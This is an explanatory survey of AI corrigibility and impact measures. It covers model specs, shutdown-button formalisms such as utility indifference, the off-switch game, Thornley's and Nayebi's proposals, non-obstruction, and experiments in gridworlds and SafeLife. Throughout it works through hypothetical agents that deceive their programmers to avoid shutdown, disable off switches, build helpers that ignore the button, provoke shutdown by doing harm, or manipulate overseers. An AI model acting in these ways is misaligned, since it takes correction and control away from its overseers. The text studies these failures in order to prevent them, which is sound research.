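Letting users decide makes sense because they know which effects of a task they want. But the 2025 rule also required the model to avoid disrupting people who weren't its users. Those people have no say when a user waives the rule, so they have to rely on the Spec's other protections. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes minimising harm in the new version as respecting firm safety limits and considering an action's foreseeable consequences.

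### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, relies more openly on judgement. Amanda Askell is the main author of its constitution, and Carlsmith wrote significant parts, as the acknowledgements in Askell and Carlsmith's *Claude's constitution* record. (Carlsmith wrote his essay on safe motives shortly before he joined the company, and speaks only for himself there.)

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) attributes most foreseeable cases of unsafe AI to harmful values, limited knowledge, or a lack of the wisdom needed to turn good values into good actions. An AI with good intentions could therefore cause a harmful side effect if it didn't know enough about its environment.

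The summary in Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* begins with being "broadly safe", which means not undermining appropriate human oversight of AI during the current period of development. Next is being "broadly ethical", which includes avoiding inappropriate, dangerous or harmful actions. Drastic and irreversible actions would often conflict with one of these. The summary sets no threshold for "dangerous" or "inappropriate", so Claude has to apply the words as a thoughtful person would. This is close to Shah's proposal that an AI should act like a well-motivated human assistant.

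### How the text enters training

During training, Anthropic has Claude criticise and revise its own answers using the principles in its constitution, according to *Anthropic Unveils New Constitution for Claude Emphasizing Understanding Over Rule Following*. The company also explains the reasons for the principles to Claude, hoping that understanding them will help it apply the principles better in new situations.

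OpenAI wrote its Spec mainly for human readers. The company trains models towards the behaviour the Spec describes, using different techniques for different parts, and then tests the models on sample scenarios. One technique is deliberative alignment, in which a model learns to reason about written rules before it answers.

OpenAI argues that intelligence alone doesn't determine which trade-offs to make between values, so even a very capable model couldn't work everything out from "be helpful and safe". Armstrong had said much the same about impact. The main difference is that he was looking for a definition to supply the missing information, while OpenAI uses instructions, examples and training.

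Neither the instructions nor the examples guarantee what a model will learn. OpenAI says its models don't fully follow the Spec partly because training can lag behind the text or accidentally conflict with it, and can't cover every situation. A model can also give the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations, which is what Yudkowsky feared would happen with a learned concept of low impact. When OpenAI released the October 2026 version, it was still exploring new training methods to help models internalise the principles, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

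## Whether corrigibility is easier to formalise than low impact

Even an AI that has learned what people mean by "low impact" may apply the idea badly in a new situation, so people will want to be able to stop it. Corrigibility looks easier to formalise than low impact because it doesn't seem to need a list of what people value. A robot can stop when someone presses a button without knowing why people care about vases but not convection currents. Carnegie Mellon researcher Nayebi (2026) calls corrigibility a more "universally neutral" safety target than human values. But Armstrong applied his criticism of low impact to corrigibility too.

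### Five requirements for a shutdown button

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), the paper that introduced the term to AI research, defines it broadly. A corrigible agent must accept correction, repair or report broken safety measures, and ensure that any new systems it builds are corrigible. The paper then studies a much smaller problem, an agent with a shutdown button.

The programmers have a utility function U_N for the agent's normal work, which may contain mistakes, and another, U_S, that rewards shutting down. They want to combine these into one utility function that meets five requirements:

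1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent anyone from pressing the button.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or get someone else to press it.
4. It builds other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it maximises U_N.

The simplest combination uses U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S if somebody does. The agent's behaviour then depends on how many points it gets for shutting down. Suppose, in an invented example, that it expects 10 points from its normal work and there is a 50% chance that someone will press the button. Deceiving its programmers would lower that chance to 10% but reduce the score from normal work to 9. If shutting down is worth 4 points, the agent's expected score is 7 if it is honest and 8.5 if it deceives them, so it deceives them.

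If shutting down is worth 20 points, the agent instead has an incentive to be shut down. Giving up 1 point to raise the chance of shutdown to 90% increases its expected score from 15 to 18.9. Soares and colleagues warn that such an agent might deliberately do something harmful to get its programmers to press the shutdown button.

They also consider penalising deception, but reject the idea. The agent would still want its programmers to believe something false, so it would search for ways to influence them that the definition of deception didn't cover. This is another example of the nearest unblocked strategy problem. They compare the penalty to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element.

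### Utility indifference

In the example, setting the value of shutdown to exactly 10 removes both incentives. But the right number changes as the agent works. If it wins a lottery and can suddenly achieve much more, it will want to avoid shutdown again. Soares and colleagues therefore adapt a technique called utility indifference from Armstrong, whose own paper on it is *Motivated Value Selection* (2015). The agent's utility is

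U = U_N if nobody presses the button

U = U_S + f(a) if somebody presses it

where a is the action the agent takes beforehand and

f(a) = E(U_N | not pressed, a) − E(U_S | pressed, a)

The first term of f adds the utility the agent would have expected from carrying on, and the second subtracts the utility it expects from shutting down. For every action a, the expected utility is therefore the same whether or not someone presses the button. The agent still shuts down when told to, because by then f is fixed and only U_S affects its choice. It also won't sacrifice any normal work to change the probability of a press.

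The proposal fails the fourth requirement completely. Soares and colleagues imagine the agent writing software to control heavy machinery on a building site. Suppose software that ignores the shutdown button scores 100 on U_N, and software that obeys it scores 99 because it takes longer to write. If the agent writes the first kind and someone presses the button, it loses a million points on U_S. But f compensates it for the whole loss. The agent therefore values the first option at 100 and the second at 99 whether or not anyone presses the button, so it writes the software that ignores the button.

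The proposal also breaks the second and third requirements, because until the button is pressed the agent plans as if that will never happen. Suppose it gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and none if it lands tails. Watching the coin is worth 5 points. The agent could instead build a mechanical arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so the formula values this plan at 10, and the agent builds the arm. If an arm already existed that pressed the button on heads, the agent would remove it. An agent that couldn't reach its button might commit to doing something destructive after bad luck, so that its programmers would press it.

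Neither failure is due to missing information about human values. Soares and colleagues assume that U_S describes a good shutdown, yet the agent still builds machines that nobody can stop. They think a different kind of reasoning about hypothetical cases might fix the coin problem, but they expect the machinery problem to be harder. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) claims to construct agents that meet all five requirements and a sixth, but *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) still called corrigibility an open problem.

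Human preferences do matter in writing U_S. If the agent is halfway through constructing a building, stopping its cranes immediately might endanger people nearby, but taking the building down first might keep parts of the agent running for days. A designer also has to decide how much effort the agent should spend on keeping its shutdown button working. Without a limit, the agent might use enormous resources checking the button over and over, like the broom with its cauldron.

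### The off-switch game

Utility indifference tries to make an agent indifferent to whether its shutdown button is pressed. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) try to give the agent a reason to want people to have that button. Their robot's goal is to do what is best for a human, but it isn't sure what that is. If she switches it off, her choice is evidence that its plan was bad for her, whereas a power cut caused by lightning would not be.

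The robot has a plan and three choices. It can carry out the plan immediately, bypassing the switch. It can propose the plan and let the human approve it or switch the robot off. It can also switch itself off, which scores 0.

Suppose the plan is worth +1 to the human with a probability of 0.6 and −1 with a probability of 0.4. (This example applies their formula but isn't in the paper.) Acting immediately has an expected value of 0.6 − 0.4, or 0.2. A human who never makes mistakes would approve the good plan and stop the bad one, so deferring to her is worth 0.6. If she makes the wrong choice with probability e, deferring is worth

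0.6(1 − e) − 0.4e = 0.6 − e

This is more than 0.2 as long as e is below 0.4. If she makes mistakes more often than that, the robot does better to ignore her.

The same calculation works for any probability p above one half that the plan is good. Acting is worth 2p − 1 and deferring is worth p − e, so the robot defers only if e is below 1 − p. The human must be less likely to make a mistake than the robot thinks its plan is to be bad. A robot that is 99% sure of its plan will defer only to someone who makes mistakes less than 1% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot that is certain what the human wants defers only if she is perfectly rational.

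They regard this as only partly a fault. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, for example, shouldn't give the child an off switch. But in this model, the machine itself decides whether a person is competent to overrule it.

Making the robot as uncertain as possible doesn't solve the problem, because it would then defer readily but have no basis for choosing which plans to propose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that their robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence it has. They acknowledge that this result assumes the human's response is the robot's only source of information about what she wants. If it had another source, it might disable the switch, use that source to learn what she wants, and then decide for itself.

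*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) shows that an AI helping even a perfectly rational person will sometimes avoid shutdown if the two know different things. For example, the AI might know that a plan is safe when the evidence the person can see suggests otherwise. Surprisingly, letting them exchange a limited amount of information can make the AI defer less.

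### A robot with the wrong beliefs

People need an off switch most when something has gone wrong inside the machine. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) examines off switches in robots whose designers made a mistake. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the theory behind the off-switch game. In his example, a safe action is worth 1 to the human, and a risky action is worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. Only the human knows which value is correct. One robot in ten has a plus sign where its reward function should have a minus sign, so it values the risky action at 2 or 54.

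A robot with this error always takes the risky action, because it thinks the action is worth at least 2. It can listen to the human and correctly work out which case it is in, but this doesn't help because it turns that information into the wrong reward. It does 50 points of damage in 5% of cases, an average loss of 2.5. It can earn at most 2 points in each of the other 95% of cases, or 1.9 on average, so the human is better off without the robot.

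Adding a shutdown button changes nothing if the robot still decides whether to obey. If the designers program it to stop on command, regardless of its calculations, the human can order the safe action and shut down any robot that disobeys, gaining 0.9 on average. But if the faulty robot can reach its goal by a route on which the button doesn't work, it takes that route and the human loses again. A simple form of utility indifference prevents this only if the detour lowers the robot's utility. If the robot could gain even a tiny reward by reusing the button's parts, it would avoid the button.

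Carey wanted a small shutdown module, simple enough for people to verify, that works even if much of the rest of the system is wrong. The robot must also have no incentive to remove or avoid it. He thought such a system was feasible but didn't provide one.

In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) finds a similar problem in a robot without programming errors. Rob, an AI assistant, is deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking could be worth anything from −10 to 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking immediately has an expected value of 40. Asking first raises this to 40.5, because there is a 10% chance that Alice dislikes the hotel and will say no.

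Now suppose Alice's answer is misleading with probability ε (epsilon), because Rob mishears it or because she is lying or deceiving herself. Asking is then worth 40.5 − 41ε, so Rob does better to book without asking once ε is above about 1.2%. If ε is 2%, booking has a positive expected value even after Alice has said no.

This shows that listening and deferring are different. Rob never loses by hearing Alice's answer if it can still do what it likes, but people want an AI to stop when they say no. Neth adds that some reasonable agents wouldn't even want to listen. An agent may avoid information that could mislead it if it gives extra weight to bad outcomes or isn't certain it will reason correctly about what it hears.

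Neth accepts that Rob *should* overrule an answer that is probably a mistake, if Rob's initial beliefs are sensible. But the uncertain robot was supposed to spare designers the job of writing a correct reward function, and now they have to give it correct initial beliefs about human preferences instead, which is presumably just as hard.

### No preference between long and short runs

*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) returns to agents that don't depend on beliefs about what their users want. Thornley asks for an agent that shuts down when someone presses the button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) sets out one of the theorems about this problem. Under some apparently modest conditions, an agent that prefers what it expects if nobody presses the button will reliably try to stop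 people from pressing it. If it prefers what it expects after a press, it will try to cause one.

An agent that does neither must therefore lack a preference. Exact indifference is fragile, since an agent that values two outcomes equally will choose the first if someone adds a penny to it. Thornley instead proposes an agent with incomplete preferences, which prefers one outcome to another only if both last the same time. Given five minutes, it would rather collect three coins than two, but it has no preference between three coins in five minutes and two coins in ten. Adding a fourth coin to the shorter run still creates no preference. Unlike utility indifference, this proposal needs no correction term to keep two utilities equal.

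Carissa Cullen, Thornley and colleagues trained agents to behave this way in *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (2026). In small grid worlds that Thorstad describes, an agent collects coins and can press a button that makes the game longer. The training rewards it for choosing at random between the available game lengths while collecting as many coins as possible in each. The agents scored close to the maximum on both.

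Thorstad objects that training agents to choose short and long games equally often makes them less useful. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in the short game or two in the long one. An ordinary agent always chooses the long game and gets two coins, while a trained agent chooses each game half the time and averages 1.5. If the long game offered 100 coins, the averages would be 100 and 50.5. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Thorstad also compares their agent to someone who reasons that they'd be richer without paying tax whether or not they go to jail, but ignores that not paying makes jail more likely.

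Some loss is unavoidable, because an agent that always extended its run to do more work would also resist shutdown. But the rule applies to every way of running longer, so it covers both a robot that plugs itself in to finish cleaning and one that cuts the wire to its off switch, although only the second is resisting anyone. People can easily tell the two apart because they know which shutdowns somebody wants. The rule also has to specify when a run ends. If an agent leaves a helper working after its own shutdown, a designer must decide whether the helper's time counts.

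Thorstad doubts that such measures are necessary to prevent a catastrophe. He compares an AI to his dog, which prefers to eat disgusting things it finds on walks but drops them when he asks. An AI might prefer to keep running until a person urgently asks it to stop, then take the request as a warning that something terrible may happen. This is plausible for an AI that already cares about what people want. But it relies on the same reasoning as the off-switch game, so Carey's faulty reward function and Neth's misleading answers could make it fail too.

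### Ranked safety objectives

Another approach keeps ordinary preferences but puts obedience above the task. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives an agent five separate objectives:

1. Wait for human approval before acting.
2. Keep the off switch working.
3. Say only true things.
4. Have a low impact, measured by changes in attainable utility.
5. Do the task.

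The agent adds up its scores on all five objectives, but each objective has a larger weight than the one below it, with gaps big enough that no success at the task can make up for breaking a safety rule. Suppose the first objective has a weight of 40 and scores 1 for waiting for approval and −1 for acting without it, while the last objective, the task, has a weight of 1 and scores between −1 and 1. Acting without approval then lowers the total by 80 points, and the task can raise it by at most 2. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal analysis, cites a December 2025 paper by Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon for a stronger version, in which the utility gap that rules out evading shutdown is infinitely larger than any task reward.

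Nayebi proves that an agent following the best policy for a single decision always waits for approval, tells the truth and leaves the switch working. The agent doesn't need the calculation in the off-switch game, because it is rewarded for waiting even if the human often makes mistakes. A second theorem covers a series of decisions by an agent that has learned its objectives imperfectly. It also requires any sub-agents to inherit the same five objectives, which is how Nayebi meets the requirement that utility indifference did not meet.

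The second theorem is much weaker than it first appears, because it guarantees little for an agent that plans ahead. It assumes that each safety margin is larger than an allowance for future rewards. One margin is smaller than α₄, the weight on low impact, and the allowance, as printed, is more than 8α₄γ/(1 − γ), where γ is the agent's discount factor. The assumption can therefore hold only if γ is below 1/9. (This calculation is not Nayebi's.) Such an agent values a reward ten steps away at less than a three-billionth of the same reward now. The theorem's upper bound on the probability of failure also grows more than ninefold with each extra step.

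Several of the objectives also leave judgements to someone else. The third rewards the agent if every statement it makes is true, so an agent could describe all the benefits of a plan, omit the risks, and still receive the full reward. The fourth has the same difficulties as attainable utility, including the choice of auxiliary goals. And an agent that waits for approval is useful only if the person approving its actions judges them well. Nayebi proves that corrigibility alone doesn't make an agent beneficial. To guarantee benefit, Nayebi assumes that the overseer stops the agent whenever the expected result is worse than shutdown, which Yudkowsky's ten overworked checkers would struggle to do.

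Nayebi also proves that no program can determine, for every agent that someone may have tampered with, whether it will ever violate these rules, although a program can check for violations over a limited number of steps. The paper suggests how developers could estimate the five scores for today's language models, but it supports its argument with proofs rather than experiments on a working agent.

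### Correction as the only goal

Ranked objectives still include a task that competes with obedience. Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, propose removing this competition by giving an AI only the goal of empowering a particular person or group, the "principal", to guide and correct it. The AI would do tasks because following instructions is part of letting the principal control it. It would value its own survival only because the principal might need it as a tool, and would accept an order to shut down.

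Short stories written for a language model to learn from illustrate the idea. An AI that finds a refrigerator door open closes it, because the principal can easily let the food get warm later but can't unspoil it. The AI then tells the principal, in case there was a reason to leave the door open. An AI that throws out all the food in a pantry as ordered is corrigible, but one that gives the unexpired cans to a food bank isn't, because it is pursuing something other than the principal's control. By the same standard, an AI that refuses to write a pamphlet denying the Holocaust is not corrigible.

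The pamphlet shows how far this goal is from ordinary good behaviour. Potham and Harms want laws and institutions to govern who can be a principal, and technical limits to prevent some harmful actions even if the principal orders them. These technical limits would be hard to combine with having only one goal. A designer would have to decide which actions to forbid and add those prohibitions from outside the goal.

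The refrigerator example raises the same problem as Armstrong's bucket. The AI treats spoiled food as irreversible and wasted electricity as easy to repeat, as a person would, although physically neither change is reversible. In another passage, an AI asked for coffee first checks that nobody will be upset if it moves the cup. To empower someone in these examples, the AI needs to know a good deal about what people mind.

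Potham and Harms suggest that an AI may not need to be perfectly corrigible at first. An AI that wants its principal to be able to correct it has a reason to report its own faults, including faults in its corrigibility. They hope this creates an "attractor", in which a nearly corrigible AI becomes more so. The argument depends on the AI noticing its faults and wanting to fix them. A small misunderstanding of which buttons count might be corrected this way, but an AI that had learned to care only about *looking* obedient would have no reason to report that fault. *The Veto Variable* (2026) traces an influential version of the idea to Christiano and concludes that no result yet settles whether the idea is true.

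The 2025 paper is a research plan and reports no results from the work it proposes. It proposes training models for corrigibility in several ways, testing models with roughly 7 billion to more than 70 billion parameters, and trying to provoke deception or resistance.

### Keeping many human goals attainable

In 2020 Turner proposed a concept called non-obstruction to explain why people would want an AI to be corrigible at all. It asks what *people* could achieve with the AI switched on, compared with what they could achieve with it off. Let S be a set of goals people might have. The AI is non-obstructive for S if, for every goal P in S,

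V_P(on) ≥ V_P(off)

Here V_P is how well people would achieve P if they pursued it as their goal, including by correcting the AI if it got in their way. An invented example compares three AIs.

| What people want | AI off | Low-impact AI | Corrigible AI | AI determined to cure the disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To cure a disease | 4 | 5 | 8 | 10 |
| To protect a forest | 5 | 5 | 7 | 1 |
| To leave things as they are | 9 | 9 | 9 | 2 |

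The last AI is the best if its designers chose the right goal, but it obstructs people who want either of the other goals. The low-impact AI is harmless because it changes little. The corrigible AI is more useful because people can direct it towards whichever goal they want. On Turner's account, low impact and corrigibility therefore both protect people against a mistake about what they want.

Non-obstruction also implicitly covers some manipulation. If an AI persuades people who want to protect the forest to let it cut the trees down, those people do worse at that goal than they would have with the AI off. An agent could evade Turner's attainable-utility formula by building a helper, but non-obstruction would count the damage whichever machine caused it.

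But S can't include every possible goal, because any AI obstructs someone whose only goal is that nobody ever switches on an AI. Armstrong's yellow light causes the same difficulty. A designer has to decide which goals are reasonable enough to include, and also predict how people would act if they had goals they don't have. Non-obstruction makes it clearer what a good AI would protect, but measuring it requires an extensive model of human beings.

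### The overseer, the correction and manipulation

A designer can formalise the simplest part of corrigibility, stopping on command, without specifying human preferences. The designer chooses a signal, such as a particular message signed with a particular key, and lists the processes that must stop when it arrives. Utility indifference and Thornley's same-length rule can then describe an agent that has no preference about whether the signal arrives, without specifying why someone might send it. Low impact has no comparable starting point, because no physical signal marks the changes that matter.

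The next step is to specify who may send the signal. A rule that accepts the signal from whoever holds a key would also accept it from someone who stole the key. If the rule names a person instead, somebody has to decide what happens when that person is drunk, is under threat, or disagrees with a colleague. Potham and Harms leave the question of AIs with several principals to later research.

Designers must also say what counts as a correction. A button press clearly counts, but in Potham and Harms's examples, so does an order to draw cats, since it changes what the AI would otherwise have done. If every order counts, the AI has to interpret orders, and to follow "tidy the site and shut down" it must know what people consider tidy.

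Manipulation is the hardest part to define, because an AI that explains its plans is supposed to influence its overseer. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) describe corrigibility as following an overseer's instructions "without inappropriately influencing them". They define a formal version, shutdown instructability, and prove that it protects people from harm and leaves them in control. In Nayebi's restatement, one condition is that the human switches the AI off whenever her evidence suggests that its plan is worse for her than shutdown. Checking this condition requires some information about her preferences, because it depends on what is good for her.

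A simpler definition can omit that information, but it also fails to account for manipulation. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* counts an agent as not resisting shutdown if it eventually shuts down. The paper acknowledges that such an agent could still resist for a while, including by improperly influencing the decision to stop it.

| Part of corrigibility | What a formula can state | What people still have to judge |
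|---|---|---|
| Obeying the button | Which processes stop, and on what signal | How to leave unfinished work safe |
| Not influencing the button | Equal expected utility, or no preference between runs of different lengths | Which ways of running longer are innocent |
| Obedient helpers | Every listed sub-agent gets the same rules | Which machines, programs and people count as helpers |
| Honesty | Every statement is true | Which true statements mislead |
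| Deference | Wait for the overseer's approval | Who the overseer is, and whether they are competent |

Armstrong's claim is therefore right about the last column but wrong about the first failures. Utility indifference failed for reasons other than a lack of human values, and a better formula might repair it. Corrigibility also has an advantage over low impact, because a corrigible AI can leave many judgements for a person to make later, whereas an impact measure has to contain people's judgements before the AI starts work. This works only as long as the judgements remain that person's own, so it depends on preventing manipulation, which is the part of corrigibility that a formula handles worst.

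## What experiments with impact penalties show

Researchers have tested impact measures in settings where mistakes are harmless, beginning with simulated worlds a few squares across. By 2020 they had moved to a world with billions of possible states, and in 2026 a method derived from attainable utility preservation restrained language models repairing real software.

### Four small worlds

In a later version of their 2018 paper, Krakovna and colleagues compared three measures: relative reachability, attainable utility, and a plain "unreachability" measure that counts only how hard it is to get back to the baseline. They combined each measure with each of the three baselines and gave the agent 10,000 practice runs in each world. They scored the agent from 0 for the bad behaviour to 1 for the behaviour its designers wanted, and hid this score from it.

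- In the sushi world, the agent should leave a diner's dish on the conveyor belt.
- In the vase world, it should not put the vase back on the belt after rescuing it.
- In the box world, it has to push a box out of its way. The shortest route jams the box into a corner for good, and a slightly longer one doesn't.
- In the off-switch world, it can disable a switch that would otherwise end the run before it reaches its goal.

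In this table, relative reachability counts only losses, and attainable utility counts both gains and losses.

| Measure | Baseline | Sushi | Vase | Box | Off switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability | Starting state | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Relative reachability or attainable utility | Starting state | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability, discounted | Inaction | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
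| Relative reachability, undiscounted | Inaction | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Attainable utility | Inaction | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability or attainable utility | Stepwise inaction | Pass | Pass | Pass | Not run |

No combination passed all four tests. Krakovna and colleagues didn't run the stepwise baseline in the off-switch world, because their way of simulating delayed effects doesn't work there. They refer readers to Turner's 2019 paper for that case.

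Some of the passes are weak evidence that a penalty works. The unreachability penalty passed the sushi test because the moving belt makes the starting state unreachable whatever the agent does. The penalty stays at its maximum of 1, so the agent behaves as if it had no penalty.

With the inaction baseline, undiscounted relative reachability passed the vase test because the agent can undo lifting the vase, so the lift brings no penalty to offset. But this measure ignores gains, so it failed the off-switch test. Counting gains protected the switch but also penalised rescuing the vase, and the agent went back to offsetting.

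An agent with no penalty scored 0.8 in the sushi world and 0.98 in the vase world, so those two tests mostly detect bad behaviour that a penalty causes. The box world gives better evidence that a penalty can help, because the unpenalised agent scored 0 there, while agents penalised using relative reachability or attainable utility scored close to 1 with every baseline.

Krakovna and colleagues also used the hidden score to choose the penalty weight β. They tried eight values between 0.1 and 300 and kept whichever scored best in each world. The experiment therefore shows that a good weight exists, but a designer who could calculate the hidden score wouldn't need an impact penalty. The method also compares every pair of states, which is practical only in tiny worlds, since a billion states would make a billion billion pairs.

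### SafeLife

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) builds a much larger test from Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. At each step, a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three living neighbours, and a living cell dies unless it has two or three. These rules produce shapes that stay still, blink, or travel across the grid. SafeLife adds an agent that can walk around and create or destroy living cells, so a careless action may set off a long chain of changes.

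The agent earns points for building patterns in blue squares or for removing red cells. There are also green patterns nearby, which the agent neither gains nor loses points for disturbing. Like the vase, they are something a good agent should leave alone without being told. Some levels also contain "spawners", which keep producing yellow cells at random.

To score side effects, Wainwright and Eckersley ran each level for 1,000 more steps after the agent finished, and did the same with a copy that the agent had never entered. They then calculated how far cells would have to move to make the two average pictures match. They did not use this score in training, because the agent would have learned to protect green cells in particular rather than to avoid side effects in general.

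The tested penalty was much simpler than relative reachability or attainable utility. The agent lost λ points whenever a cell changed from its starting condition and regained them if the cell changed back. The results below are averages over 100 levels, each played ten times. A damage score of 0 means no side effects.

| Task | λ | Share of task done | Damage to green | Damage to yellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
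| Build, no spawners | 0 | 0.48 | 0.35 | – |
| | 1 | 0.42 | 0.21 | – |
| | 1.5 | 0.26 | 0.13 | – |
| Remove, no spawners | 0 | 0.76 | 0.27 | – |
| | 1 | 0.70 | 0.19 | – |
| | 1.5 | 0.49 | 0.12 | – |
| Remove, with spawners | 0 | 0.76 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.91 |
| | 1 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| | 1.5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

Without spawners, a moderate penalty was a reasonable tradeoff. In the removal task, a λ of 1 reduced damage to green patterns by about 30% and the work done by about 8%, though the agent took more than twice as long. Raising λ to 1.5 reduced the damage by more than half, but the agent completed only about two-thirds as much of the task as it did with no penalty. No setting brought the damage close to zero while the agent still did most of its work.

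With spawners, the penalty repeated the failure from the sushi world on a larger scale, making the agent far more destructive towards the yellow patterns. The agent lost λ points for each new yellow cell and regained them by destroying the cell, so it had a reason to wipe out yellow cells as they appeared. Wainwright and Eckersley say the agent would rather destroy a spawner than let it create new patterns. In the removal task, a λ of 0.5 raised the yellow damage from 0.09, about what random variation alone produces, to 0.91. At a λ of 1.5 the yellow patterns were safe again, but only because the agent had almost stopped acting.

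In a third kind of level, the agent only had to reach an exit. It could walk through yellow patterns, which soon grow back, or through blinking green ones, which don't. Unpenalised agents reached the exit 64% of the time. A λ of just 0.1 reduced this to 6.7%, and the damage to green patterns rose slightly, from 0.62 to 0.65. The penalty is the same whether or not a cell will recover, so it gave the agent no reason to prefer the yellow route. The agents also had no memory and often walked in circles, which probably explains some of the failures.

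Wainwright and Eckersley thought relative reachability and attainable utility preservation might do better, but said both needed more research before anyone could use them in worlds this large.

### Attainable utility in SafeLife

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) took up that problem in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*. The original method gave every state its own random reward, which an agent can learn only by visiting states repeatedly. In a world with billions of states, an agent would need far too much experience.

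Turner and colleagues' solution was to generate an auxiliary reward with a neural network. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps. They used its observations to train an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress its input and then reconstruct it. This one compressed each view of the grid into a single number, which became the auxiliary reward. A second network then learned, over a million steps, how much of this reward the agent could get from any position.

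For the remaining 3.9 million steps, the agent trained on its real task with the usual attainable-utility penalty. The penalty's weight, λ, rose gradually from 0.001 to 0.1 so that the agent could learn the task before the penalty became large. Nobody told the agent that green cells mattered or chose the auxiliary goal for its connection with them.

The next table compares this agent with one trained by the same algorithm without a penalty.

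| Task | Reward | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Build, few green cells | Slightly higher | 28% of the unpenalised agent's |
| Remove | About equal | About 75% |
| Build, more green cells | Lower | 63% |
| Build, with spawners | 111% | 39% |

The most impressive result came from the task with spawners. A simple starting-state penalty like Wainwright and Eckersley's usually left the agent wandering without earning any reward, whereas the agent trained with attainable utility preservation earned more than the unpenalised agent and did less than half the damage. In the removal task and the harder building task, the agent with the simple penalty protected green cells better but earned less reward. Turner and colleagues point out that when nothing else is changing, a penalty on changed cells is nearly the same as the side-effect score.

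This is the best evidence in the series for a value-free measure, since using a meaningless goal protected patterns the designers cared about. Turner and colleagues suspect that destroying a pattern makes many different goals harder to achieve, so almost any one of them can be used to detect the damage. A simpler version, which assigned random scores to a blurred view of the grid and used no autoencoder, also removed 48% of the side effects in the task with spawners but did little in the other tasks.

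The size of the benefit is uncertain. In the main experiment, the method reduced side effects in the easiest building task to 28% of the unpenalised level, but in a second experiment on the same task with the same default settings, it reduced them to just over half. Turner and colleagues report that performance varied with the randomly generated set of levels. In the main experiment, they also tested the agents on the same eight levels used for training. When every run used a new level instead, some versions of the method still reduced side effects without losing reward, although side effects generally rose as the number of levels grew.

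The penalty weight, λ, still had to be chosen carefully. A final λ of 0.5 made the agent more conservative, and at higher values it stopped moving entirely. Using four or eight auxiliary goals gave worse results than using one, the opposite of what Turner had found in small grids. Turner and colleagues couldn't explain this, or why the penalty sometimes helped the agent earn more reward. The penalty may have happened to guide the agent's learning, in which case some of the improvement had nothing to do with caution.

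In a note later added to his web post *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner rejects part of the thinking behind the paper. He calls it a misconception to treat a reward function as specifying an agent's goal, and now thinks rewards shape the network's habits during training. If he is right, these experiments show that a penalty can train careful habits into a small network. They don't show how a system would behave if it searched for the plan with the highest penalised score, as Yudkowsky and Armstrong feared.

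### A penalty made of opinions

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, released by William Overman and Mohsen Bayati in May 2026, adapts the attainable-utility penalty to language-model agents, which have no ready-made list of states or table of what they could achieve. It keeps the form of the penalty but replaces the learned value functions with "overseers", which can be anything that gives an action a number, such as smaller language models.

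The agent proposes several actions, each with a score U for how useful it seems. One of them is a cautious baseline, such as doing nothing or making the smallest possible change. Every overseer i gives each action a a score qᵢ(a). The penalty is

Δ(a) = Σ |qᵢ(a) − qᵢ(baseline)|

and the system carries out the action with the highest U(a) − λΔ(a). Suppose the baseline has a U of 0.2 and a more ambitious action has a U of 0.9, and the overseers' scores for the two differ by a total of 1.5. The system chooses the ambitious action only if λ is below 0.7/1.5, or about 0.47.

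The penalty uses an absolute value, so it also rises when an overseer prefers the ambitious action to the baseline. Turner penalised gains to discourage resistance to shutdown, but that reason doesn't apply when a reviewer thinks one piece of code is cleaner than another.

Armstrong and Levinstein had worried that a designer lowering the weight by hand could step straight past the safe range. Overman and Bayati let the weight adjust itself. After each action, somebody or something reports a loss ℓ, which in the simplest case is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. The new weight is

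λ + η(ℓ − α)

where α is the violation rate the designer will tolerate and η (eta) sets how quickly the weight moves. If α is 5% and η is 0.3, a violation raises λ by 0.285 and a safe action lowers it by 0.015. Nineteen safe actions therefore cancel one violation, and λ holds steady when one action in twenty is a violation.

The guarantee follows from adding up these changes. After n actions, the total change in λ is η times the number of violations minus ηαn. Dividing by ηn shows that the violation rate equals α plus the total change in λ divided by ηn. But λ can't rise for ever. Above some level L, the penalty outweighs any gain in usefulness, so the system always chooses the baseline. Overman and Bayati assume that the baseline never causes a violation, so λ starts falling again. If λ₀ is the starting weight, this gives

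violation rate ≤ α + ((L − λ₀)/η + 1)/n

For example, if L is 3, λ₀ is 0 and η is 0.3, the rate can exceed the target by at most 3.7 percentage points after 300 actions and 0.37 points after 3,000.

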